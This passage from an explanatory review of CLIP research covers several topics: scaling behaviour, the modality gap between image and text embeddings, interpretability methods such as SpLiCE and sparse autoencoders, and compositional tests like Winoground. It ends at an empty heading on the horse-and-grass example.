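To test the theory, the researchers trained CLIP on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs from DFN, with pools of negatives between 1% and 100% of that size. Their training method approximates a comparison with the entire pool while loading only a small batch at each step. Accuracy on ImageNet and in retrieval rose with the size of the pool until it reached a critical size, then levelled off. This critical size grew with the dataset and was closer to n than to √n.

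That fits the bound for shared negatives, but only roughly, since the experiment covered three dataset sizes and five pool sizes for each. The theory also can't predict the critical size from scratch, because with cosine similarities and a temperature of 0.01, K₂ contains a factor of e⁴⁰⁰ (more than 10¹⁷³). The result doesn't mean that a batch should contain millions of pairs, because the pool is everything a pair is compared with over the whole of training, and ordinary CLIP training also supplies new negatives at every step.

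### When a larger text encoder lowers accuracy

Scaling studies usually enlarge both encoders together. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, varied them separately. They paired five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) with six text encoders (3 to 145 million) and trained all 30 pairs on CC-3M and again on CC-12M.

For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. The standard base-size CLIP, trained on CC-12M, averaged 37.7% over 30 zero-shot tasks with its usual 63-million-parameter text encoder and 38.1% with an 18-million-parameter one. Linear probes showed no such decline, so the larger text encoders weren't damaging the image embeddings, but the two encoders worked together less well on new tasks.

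Char and colleagues trace the decline to overfitting. Larger text encoders always lowered the training loss on CC-12M, even where they lowered zero-shot accuracy. To test this cause, they increased weight decay in one encoder at a time. The starting point was a base-size image encoder with the largest text encoder:

| Weight decay doubled in | Average zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither encoder | 37.0% |
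| Text encoder only | 39.3% |
| Both encoders | 38.5% |

Doubling weight decay only in the image encoder lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Stronger weight decay in the text encoder raised accuracy above 38.2%, the best result any text encoder had reached with this image encoder under normal weight decay. Dropout, another way to limit overfitting, also worked when used only in the text encoder.

When Char and colleagues held back part of CC-12M, the models with oversized text encoders were better at matching the unseen images and captions, so they weren't overfitting in the usual sense of memorising the training pairs and failing on new ones. They had learned more about how CC-12M's captions relate to its images, but what they learned transferred less well to prompts and other datasets. This is a practical example of the earlier theoretical point that a lower contrastive loss doesn't guarantee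 better classification.

The effect may fade with more data. Both training sets were much smaller than CLIP's, and the largest image encoder showed no decline on CC-12M. Char and colleagues expect the best text encoder size to increase as the data grows and the captions improve.

### Why size leaves effective robustness largely unchanged

Larger models make fewer errors on both shifted and ordinary images. On a plot of accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on ordinary ones, a model's effective robustness is its height above the line that ordinary classifiers follow. If scaling moves the model up a roughly parallel line, both accuracies rise but its effective robustness stays about the same.

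The accuracies that Nezhurina and colleagues list for large models allow a rough check. The last column uses Recht and colleagues' line for ordinary classifiers.

| Model and training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 4.4 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | 75.5% | 69.8% | 6.2 |
| CLIP, DataComp | 79.2% | 72.1% | 4.4 |
| MaMMUT, DataComp | 80.3% | 73.8% | 4.8 |
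| CLIP, DFN | 81.4% | 74.6% | 4.4 |

The LAION and DFN models differ by six points in ImageNet accuracy but have the same effective robustness, meaning they are equally far above the line. OpenAI's model is unusually far above it despite its low accuracy, although another evaluation gives the model 69.0% on ImageNetV2, which would reduce its margin to 5.4 points. Model size also makes little difference. The large and largest SigLIP 2 models are 5.4 and 5.7 points above the line, although the largest is 2.5 points more accurate on ImageNet.

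This is probably because more pairs from the same source contain the same mixture of styles, viewpoints and backgrounds. Additional pairs and parameters help the model learn that mixture more precisely, which improves results on both kinds of test. Changing the mixture can improve results on one much more than on the other, as when researchers replaced some of CLIP's training photographs with drawings. Taori and colleagues' experiments with random subsets of a dataset also support this explanation.

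The evidence about scale is less direct for sketches and the other difficult test sets. In Cherti and colleagues' study, the exponents for models trained on LAION are similar for ImageNet (0.11) and its shifted versions (0.13), which suggests accuracy on the two improves together. For OpenAI's models they are 0.16 and 0.24, so errors on shifted images fell considerably faster than errors on ImageNet. That could mean larger models gained effective robustness, but ordinary classifiers also improve quickly on some of these sets once they pass a certain accuracy. The study didn't separate the two possibilities.

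### Why predicting accuracy doesn't explain it

A scaling law can forecast a model's accuracy without identifying what the model learned from the additional data. Researchers fit the exponent and the floor to the results, separately for each dataset and test, rather than deriving them from the contrastive loss. OpenAI's and LAION's models had the same loss and architecture but different exponents, and the formula doesn't explain the difference.

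A smooth curve is also compatible with several explanations. Accuracy could rise because the training data contains more examples of rare concepts, because it covers more visual styles, or because a larger network makes better use of the same images. These studies usually increase compute, data and model size together, so the curve can't separate these causes. It also averages over very different cases. In the 100-billion-pair experiment, ImageNet accuracy barely moved while Bengali retrieval was still improving, and a curve for ImageNet alone would not have shown that improvement.

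## The gap between image and text embeddings

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 COCO photos and their captions with CLIP, and found that the photos and captions occupied separate regions of the shared space. This separation, known as the modality gap, is unexpected because contrastive training pulls each image towards its own text. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, which is a long way on a sphere of radius 1.

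### Why classification still works

Imagine embeddings with only two numbers. The first depends on whether the input is an image or a text, and the second on whether it concerns dogs or cats:

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Dog photo | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Cat photo | (0.8, −0.6) |
| "dog" | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| "cat" | (−0.8, −0.6) |

All four vectors have length one. The dog photo's similarity to "dog" is 0.8 × (−0.8) + 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.28, and its similarity to "cat" is −1.00, so the model classifies it correctly. Yet the dog photo is closer to the cat photo (0.28) than to the word "dog". This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, which only ranks texts for a given image. The gap lowers both text scores by 0.64, so their ranking and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

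The contrastive loss also compares images only with texts. At a temperature of 0.01, these four embeddings give a loss of almost zero, so training would do almost nothing to close the gap.

### Initialisation and temperature

The gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. Networks without nonlinear activation functions showed little narrowing, while each nonlinear layer tended to narrow the cone further. Different random weights produce different cones, so the image and text embeddings start out apart.

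To see why training doesn't close the gap, the researchers shifted a trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance and rose as the gap narrowed. At higher temperatures the loss no longer rose in this way, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap.

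They also trained models from scratch on COCO. With ordinary initialisation, the distance between the centres of the image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they rotated the text embeddings before training to remove the initial gap, the distance grew from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting position therefore affects the size of the final gap, but training can create a gap even when there is almost no gap at the start.

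In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) removed the difference between images and texts by training both encoders on images. The encoders started with identical weights and were trained to match altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the centres of their embeddings ended up 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the centres were about 0.07 apart.

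They attribute the gap to a low temperature, which makes the loss from mistakes very large. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.5 with a wrong caption and 0.3 with the right one. At a temperature of 0.01, its loss is about (0.5 − 0.3)/0.01 = 20. If the model changes these similarities to 0.41 and 0.39, the loss falls to about 2, although the wrong caption still ranks first. The model can make the similarities nearly equal by packing the texts into a tight cluster far from the images. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap".

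### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann et al., 2024) attributes the gap mainly to photos containing far more information than their captions. The image encoder can't predict which details a caption will include, which limits how closely the image embedding can match the text embedding. Beyond that limit, the model can lower the loss only by moving image embeddings away from those of the wrong texts, and this pushes the image and text embeddings apart.

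They tested this with pictures of digits that varied in properties such as colour, size and thickness. They kept the pictures the same and changed how many of these properties the captions named. As the captions became more complete, the gap shrank and accuracy rose. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which is strong evidence against initialisation as the main cause. On real web data from CC12M, cutting captions to half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

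The gap may also help the model express uncertainty. Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the shortest captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with a fixed one. Both became similarly uncertain about which caption belonged to an image, but the one with the fixed temperature did so by widening its gap more.

Unequal information can't be necessary for the gap, however, because Mager and colleagues gave their two encoders equally altered copies of the same digits. In each of these experiments, the model can't match every pair with certainty, because of noise, missing details or wrong captions. In a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, the barrier to closing the gap disappeared once they removed the mismatched pairs. Uncertain matches combined with a low temperature therefore seem to be the best explanation so far, and CLIP's training has both.

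### Unused dimensions

In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) propose a different cause. They prove that with unlimited data and no limits on the encoders, the loss is lowest when each image embedding coincides with its text embedding and the pairs are spread evenly over the sphere. Even if the image embeddings and the text embeddings must each stay within a cone, the centres of the two cones coincide at the minimum.

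The result changes when images and texts occupy different subspaces. For example, if all the images lie on one plane and all the texts on another that crosses it along a line, the angle between the two centres at the lowest loss equals the smallest angle between the planes. On COCO, Yi and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings each leave some dimensions unused and that their subspaces overlap only partly. They conclude that this dimension collapse is the true origin of the gap.

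That conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem assumes that the angle between the two sheets can't fall below some positive minimum, so it doesn't explain why the encoders use different subspaces or why training doesn't rotate them together. It also assumes that each image has one correct text, whereas many web captions fit many images. Uncertain matches could cause the encoders to use different dimensions.

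### What closing the gap does to accuracy

Yi and colleagues compared three ways of changing the embeddings of a trained CLIP model. The first shifts the image embeddings towards the text embeddings. The second deletes the few dimensions in which images and texts differ most. This idea comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that two dimensions are enough to separate images from texts perfectly. The third, which Yi and colleagues introduced, keeps only the dimensions that images and texts share.

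| Method | Angle between centres, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% |
| Shift | 7.0° | 81.0% | 54.5% | 60.4% |
| Delete dimensions | 72.5° | 14.9% | 6.4% | 49.5% |
| Keep shared dimensions | 5.4° | 86.4% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Nearly closing the gap with the third method lowered accuracy only slightly. Smaller shifts can improve it a little. When Liang and colleagues searched for the best gap size for each dataset, accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 with a wider gap, and from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images with a narrower one. Widening the gap also made CLIP slightly less likely to give offensive labels to photos of faces.

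A shift can lower accuracy because it favours some classes. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, derive the effect. Let g be the vector from the centre of the texts to the centre of the images. Subtracting αg from an image x and adding αg to a class text t changes their score to

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t+\alpha g)=x\cdot t+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t-\alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

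For a given image, only the first and third terms differ between classes. Suppose a dog photo scores 0.29 with "dog" and 0.27 with "cat", and that g · t is −0.30 for "dog" and −0.36 for "cat". With α = 0.5, the third term adds 0.15 to "dog" and 0.18 to "cat". The totals become 0.44 and 0.45, so the prediction changes from "dog" to "cat".

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten datasets. After a shift with α = 0.5, the classes that rank higher under the formula received more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. They also received more of the images that the model had classified correctly before the shift. The formula predicts fairly well which classes gain, even though it leaves out the rescaling of the vectors to length one after the shift.

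Training can change the gap more selectively. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and swapped some image and text embeddings when calculating the loss. Some negatives then came from the same modality as the embedding they were compared with, so separating images from texts no longer lowered the loss as easily.

| Fine-tuning method | Distance between centres | Right COCO caption found | ImageNet accuracy |
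|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Usual loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

Swapping 1% of the pairs gave the best ImageNet accuracy, but the model with the smallest gap had by far the worst. The improvement is also hard to attribute to the gap because the runs with swapped pairs started from a temperature of 0.02, while the usual run started from 0.01. All four models were much less accurate than OpenAI's base-size CLIP, which scores about 68% without this fine-tuning.

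Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 models and found that those with larger gaps tended to be slightly more accurate, but that model size, embedding size and training data mattered more. After accounting for these factors, they found that smaller gaps went with better results. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models, and closing it does not reliably improve a model.

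### Are similarities between images reliable?

The loss never compares two images directly, and several papers have concluded that CLIP's image-to-image similarities are unreliable. Two photos can be equally similar to the text "cat" whether their embeddings are close together or far apart, so training doesn't seem to determine the distance between them.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this holds for one text but not for many. In two dimensions, suppose one text lies at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). An image with similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to these texts can only lie at (0.8, 0.6). In general, let the rows of T be d text embeddings and let s be an image's similarities to them. Then

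$$s=Tx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=T^{-1}s$$

Once the similarities to the texts fix every image's position, they also fix the similarities between images.

This requires d texts that point in independent directions, which d different texts may not do. If the texts leave some dimensions unused, as Yi and colleagues found on COCO, training only partly determines the images' positions in those dimensions. The argument also shows only that training determines the similarities, not that they suit a particular task.

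The experiments are more persuasive. On an easy set of cat and dog photos, CLIP's average precision was 99.3% when searching with text and 87.1% when searching with a photo. The image-only models DINOv2 and DINOv3 scored only 81.8% and 84.3% when searching with a photo, which counts against earlier work that blamed such results on CLIP's training not comparing images with each other. A single photo leaves the task ambiguous, since a user who submits a photo of a cat on a sofa might be looking for other sofas.

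Herzog and Wang improved CLIP's image search while still comparing images with images. They kept only the embedding directions in which prompts for ImageNet's class names vary most. This raised a large CLIP model's average precision on 13 datasets from 53.7% to 61.3%. An earlier method, which converts the query photo into an artificial word, reached 57.0%, and its success had seemed to confirm that CLIP's image similarities were faulty. Herzog and Wang's method also helped SigLIP 2, whose training, unlike CLIP's, includes comparisons between images. The method apparently works by discarding everything except the main object, and it made searching driving photos by weather or time of day slightly worse.

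Herzog and Wang acknowledge that they haven't shown CLIP's image similarities to be flawless. On photos of Oxford landmarks, the large CLIP model reached 57.1%, or 64.5% with their method, while DINOv3 reached 91.4%. The two models trained on different data, so the lack of image-to-image comparisons in CLIP's training may not explain the difference, but CLIP is clearly not the best choice for every image search.

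### Aligning separately trained models

If image-text scores determine where images lie, two models with the same scores should have the same arrangement of embeddings, apart from its orientation. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that this is approximately true. They compared three pairs of models:

- OpenAI's base-size CLIP and a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M
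- OpenAI's large CLIP and SigLIP
- OpenAI's large CLIP and FLAVA, another image-text model

The test images came from five datasets covering pets, textures and everyday objects. After subtracting each model's average embedding, the researchers found the orthogonal map Q that brought the first model's image embeddings closest to the second model's embeddings of the same images. An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them.

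On pet photos, the map raised the average cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought their text embeddings much closer together, although the researchers fitted it without any text. A map fitted on 10 to 15 pet breeds worked almost as well for the remaining breeds, and a map fitted on pets also worked on a dataset of everyday objects. More flexible maps aligned the image embeddings better but the text embeddings worse.

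Classification accuracy after alignment was close to the second model's own, and in some cases higher. One of the tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because it applies Q to both the images and the texts of the first model. Q preserves angles, so the first model's predictions should hardly change. A better test compares the first model's rotated images with the second model's own embeddings, and nearest-neighbour classification also matched the second model's performance there.

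The proof uses the same algebra as Herzog and Wang's. Let x and x′ be the two models' embeddings of an image, and let T and T′ contain their embeddings of the same texts. If the image-text scores agree, then

$$Tx=T'x' \quad\Rightarrow\quad x'=(T')^{-1}T\,x$$

Every image therefore goes through the same linear map. Both x and x′ have length one, and if the images are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can preserve all those lengths. The texts must then go through the same map for their scores with the images to stay the same.

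The ideal score explains why the scores might agree. Gupta and colleagues prove that two datasets lead to the same ideal scores, up to a constant, if their developers selected images and texts independently of each other. LAION-400M doesn't meet this condition, because its developers filtered the pairs with OpenAI's CLIP. The first two models therefore weren't fully independent, and the filter could have made them more alike.

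### Do all models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from images, text or something else. Two models agree in this sense if they treat the same things as similar, even if their embeddings lie in different places, so the modality gap does not refute the claim. In the two-dimensional example, the two photos are exactly as similar to each other as the two words are, despite the gap.

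Gupta and colleagues' result supports only a narrow version of the claim. All their models learned from image-text pairs with contrastive losses, so similar results could reflect similar training. Supporting the broader hypothesis would require evidence from models that learned only from images or only from text.

Some of that evidence is favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that separately trained vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects subtle human judgments. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. One rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps these directions from one model to another, including for words not used in the fitting. Adding a word's rotated direction from a text-only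 model to part of an image's representation changed which object a vision-language model reported there.

Critics reply that the agreement is coarse. In an example from *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), a vision model matches a photo of a car with a photo of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the first photo's caption with a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are cars, but the two models organise cars differently. The paper also finds that the reported tendency of stronger language models to agree more with vision models weakens for newer models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that the trend with model size weakens when the comparison includes distances as well as which items are neighbours.

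CLIP's image and text embeddings show limited agreement about which classes are similar. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours once by image embeddings and once by text embeddings. On CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet, about half of all pairs of neighbours were in opposite order in the two rankings, as would be expected if the rankings were unrelated. This measure weights the order of very distant classes as heavily as that of close ones, so it may understate agreement about close classes, which matters more.

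Agreement can also have less interesting causes. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the similarity between language models to shared architecture and data statistics rather than a common model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues suggesting that some of the measured agreement may be due to chance.

The most direct challenge comes from *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026), which finds that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. It traces this to the data, so larger models shouldn't fix it. The successful rotation of word directions doesn't necessarily contradict this finding, because it concerns how models act on things that have names, while a full image representation also includes details that text rarely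 describes. The evidence therefore favours partial convergence, strongest for the objects and categories that people name. CLIP's zero-shot ability doesn't depend on stronger convergence, because its training pairs connect images with words directly.

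## Which concepts and relations the embeddings hold

CLIP's embeddings contain information about objects, colours, places and styles. They also contain some information about how objects relate to each other, but the similarity score between an image and a text often doesn't reflect it. CLIP can therefore recognise a horse and grass in a photo but fail to score "the horse is eating the grass" higher than "the grass is eating the horse".

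### Neurons that respond to one idea in several forms

The first evidence of readable structure came from single neurons, the units in a network that each output one number. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the image encoder of one of OpenAI's CLIP models. They found the dataset images that activated each neuron most, and used optimisation to generate images that activated it even more strongly. One neuron responded to pictures of spiders, images of the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. According to OpenAI, most of the model's neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to emotions, others to famous people, regions of the world or styles of art.

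Such neurons help explain how a single prompt can work for photographs, drawings and logos. If all three activate the same neuron, the text encoder only has to match that neuron's contribution to the embedding.

Not every concept has its own neuron. CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photo, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers never found a "San Francisco" neuron. They suspect that many neurons together carry this information.

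CLIP's response to words as well as objects also causes errors. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating that neuron. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because the picture included a handwritten note saying "iPod". Goh and colleagues confirmed such errors with linear probes as well as zero-shot classification, so the errors don't depend on comparing the image with a prompt.

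The training data helps explain this mistake. When a web image contains a product's name, its caption often mentions the product, so reading the name is a good way to find the right caption. Apples labelled "iPod" are so rare on the web that training hardly penalises the error.

### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

Single neurons don't cover every concept, so researchers also look for directions in the embedding space. A direction can combine many neurons, and an embedding can contain more or less of it. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP's text encoder to provide directions that already have names.

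Their dictionary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M's captions, after removing near-synonyms. To compensate for the modality gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image and the average dictionary embedding from each word. It then looks for a short list of words whose weighted sum is close to the image embedding z:

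$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\|Cw-z\|^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i$$

The columns of C are the word embeddings, and w contains their weights. The first term penalises a poor match, and the second penalises large weights, which sets most of them to exactly zero. Weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

If the word directions were perpendicular, each weight would be the image's similarity to that word minus λ, or zero if the result were negative. Suppose a photo has similarities of 0.8 with "dog", 0.5 with "grass" and 0.1 with "car". With λ = 0.2, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the description is "dog" and "grass". Real word directions overlap, so a program has to find all the weights together. In the experiments, most images needed 5 to 20 words.

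These lists can reveal unexpected patterns in a dataset. SpLiCE associated ImageNet's monarch butterflies with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the monarch photos in the validation set include purple flowers.

The method assumes that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet photos in opposite corners of a blank image and tried to rebuild the combined image's embedding as a weighted sum of the two photos' embeddings. The best weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a simple average, but the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the real embedding, so it accounts for about 58% (0.76²) of that embedding's squared length. The match was better for two joined captions, with a cosine similarity of 0.88.

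### Learning the directions from data

A dictionary of words can miss anything that people don't usually describe in one or two words. A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions instead. It computes a list of activations from an embedding x, sets the negative ones to zero, and tries to rebuild x from the rest:

$$a=\max(0,\,xW),\qquad \hat x=aD$$

Each row of D is a learned direction. Training adjusts W and D to make x̂ close to x while keeping most activations at zero. Researchers then have to work out what each direction means, usually from the images that activate it most.

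The directions are not unique. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) explains that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, and that a small change in sparsity or dictionary size can produce a very different dictionary. The paper proposes checking a learned dictionary against concepts that people have labelled. For example, if a few of its directions add up to the labelled direction for "striped", that is some evidence that the dictionary has found meaningful structure. If it recovers none of the labelled concepts, there is reason to doubt that it has.

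*Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses labels during training and assigns a group of directions to each concept, so the "animal" part of an embedding can still distinguish dogs from other animals. This improved searches for images similar in one respect, such as the animal shown, regardless of the rest of the scene.

### What a good reconstruction proves

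In Bhalla and colleagues' tests, SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but were often no closer to the originals than embeddings built from random directions. The researchers suggest that the missing part is mostly noise. Some of it has meaning, though, since adding ImageNet's class names, including many animal species, to the dictionary significantly raised ImageNet accuracy. The missing part could also include positions and relations, which a list of words can't express.

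Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, found much larger losses with SpLiCE, using a different CLIP model. Their own method, EZPC, gives every image an activation for every concept instead of choosing a few. They trained it on 80% of each dataset's classes. The scores below are the harmonic mean of its accuracy on these classes and on the remaining 20%:

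| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.8% | 69.3% | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| EZPC | 40.3% | 68.2% | 46.5% | 48.1% |
| SpLiCE | 27.0% | 38.9% | 7.0% | 30.0% |

EZPC multiplies the image embedding v and the class embedding t by the same matrix A, whose columns stand for concepts such as "has feathers". The score for a class is the dot product of the two lists of activations:

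$$(vA)\cdot(tA)=v\,AA^{\top}t^{\top}$$

One can therefore see exactly how much each concept adds to the score. But if AAᵀ is the identity matrix, the scores equal CLIP's whatever the columns of A mean. Any rotation of the embedding space has this property, even if someone names the new axes at random. Matching CLIP's predictions thus shows that the activations keep the information behind those predictions, but it does not show that the activation named "has feathers" measures feathers.

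To prevent meaningless columns, Ozdemir and colleagues start with the text embeddings of the concept names and penalise changes to them. A second term rewards agreement with CLIP's predictions. When they raised its weight from 1 to 100, accuracy on the training classes of ImageNet-100 rose from 69.9% to 70.6%, but the explanations became less informative as unrelated concepts began to appear in them.

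Changing a concept and checking the effect gives stronger evidence about what it means. Bhalla and colleagues set SpLiCE's weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photos of celebrities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% at detecting glasses, but only from 97% to 96% at classifying gender. Those two concepts evidently carried much of the information about glasses and little about gender.

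Looking for a single direction per concept may be a mistake. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that a language model places the days of the week around a closed curve and colours on a curved surface. Moving the model's internal state from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of its answers, so the model appears to use this arrangement.

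A sparse autoencoder could represent such a curve with a few directions that span the plane it lies in, or with seven directions that each respond to one day. Both can rebuild the seven points perfectly, but the second doesn't show that Wednesday is next to Thursday. In practice, the autoencoders produced a mixture of the two, with some directions covering a small part of the curve and others duplicating each other.

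The paper also proves that a low error is enough under strict conditions. For a curve in a plane, two of the learned directions must span that plane, and every pair of directions in the dictionary must have a cosine below 1/3. The proof assumes an idealised way of choosing the activations, which a trained autoencoder only approximates. The experiments used a language model and artificial data, so they don't show which of CLIP's concepts are curved. Colour, time of day and camera angle are plausible candidates because they vary continuously.

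### When new combinations require perpendicular directions

If an embedding is the sum of one vector for colour and one for shape, a classifier trained on some combinations of colour and shape can recognise others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves, under strong assumptions, that this structure is also necessary for such generalisation, and that the colour and shape directions must be perpendicular.

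The proof considers a fixed encoder and properties with two values each, such as red or blue and circle or square. Someone trains a linear classifier for each property by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, using only some of the combinations. The paper then requires three things:

- The embedding space has room for every combination of answers.
- The classifiers label every combination correctly, including those left out of training.
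- Their predicted probabilities are the same whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on.

With two properties, a permitted training set contains any three of the four combinations. Suppose the embeddings are

| | Circle | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Red | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Changing blue to red adds (1, 0), and changing a circle to a square adds (0, 1), so the two steps are perpendicular. The colour classifier, trained on everything except the red circle, puts its boundary halfway between the two colours, where the first number is 0.5. The red circle falls on the correct side, and the same is true if any other combination is left out instead.

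Suppose instead that changing a circle to a square adds (1, 1). The blue square moves to (1, 1) and the red square to (2, 1). The embeddings are still sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, but the two steps are no longer perpendicular. Trained without the red circle, the classifier places the boundary between blue and red where the first coordinate is 1.5, so it labels the red circle, at (1, 0), as blue. Leaving out the blue square also causes an error, so the classifier labels the missing example correctly for only two of the four training sets.

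The proof relies on a known result that, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent eventually finds the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Because the probabilities must be equal, all red examples must be equally far from the boundary, and so must all blue ones. Changing the shape therefore can't move an embedding towards or away from the colour boundary, so the shape step is perpendicular to the colour step. The step from blue to red must also be the same for circles and squares, so each embedding is the sum of a colour part and a shape part.

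Sums with perpendicular steps are also sufficient in this setting. The embeddings need at least as many dimensions as there are properties, but this minimum doesn't grow with the number of values each property can take. For example, six properties require at least six dimensions, whether each has two values or a hundred.

To test how closely real models fit, the researchers took images of known combinations and averaged the embeddings that shared each value. In the part of the space that the classifiers used, sums of these averages explained 40% to 60% of the variation between embeddings for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, compared with 12% to 42% for random baselines. Steps for different properties were close to perpendicular, with average cosines of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

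Models that fitted the sum better were also more accurate on new combinations. None fitted it perfectly, yet many of their answers were correct, because a correct answer only requires an embedding to be on the right side of the boundary. The theorem's condition is stricter, since the probability must be the same after every permitted choice of training data. The result describes an ideal that would guarantee generalisation, but a model without this structure can still be right about a particular image.

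The paper notes that a list of properties can't capture which attribute belongs to which object. For a red cube next to a blue sphere, a simple sum is

$$v=v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}}$$

Adding the vectors for each attribute and object gives the same sum for a blue cube next to a red sphere as for a red cube next to a blue sphere. This additive structure helps a model recognise new combinations in a single object, but it isn't enough for binding, which means representing which attribute or role belongs to which object.

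### Same words, different pictures

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models with pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Four experts wrote 400 such pairs and found a matching picture for each caption.

An example counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for both pictures, and towards the image score if it picks the right picture for both captions. It counts towards the group score if the model does both, which requires both correct pairings to score higher than both incorrect ones. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores, so the group score expected by chance is 16.67%.

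| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| Random scores | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |

CLIP can score below chance because its errors are systematic. If one picture fits the shared words better, CLIP may match both captions to it, which always fails the image score. Thrush and colleagues saw this most clearly when both pictures came from the same photo series, where CLIP's group score was zero.

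Some of the difficulty comes from things other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models (2023)* cites an analysis which found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. CLIP did far better on the 26 examples in which reordering changed a word's part of speech, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", where the words themselves indicate different things to look for. Its text score on these was 80.77%, slightly above the human score.

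### The horse and the grass

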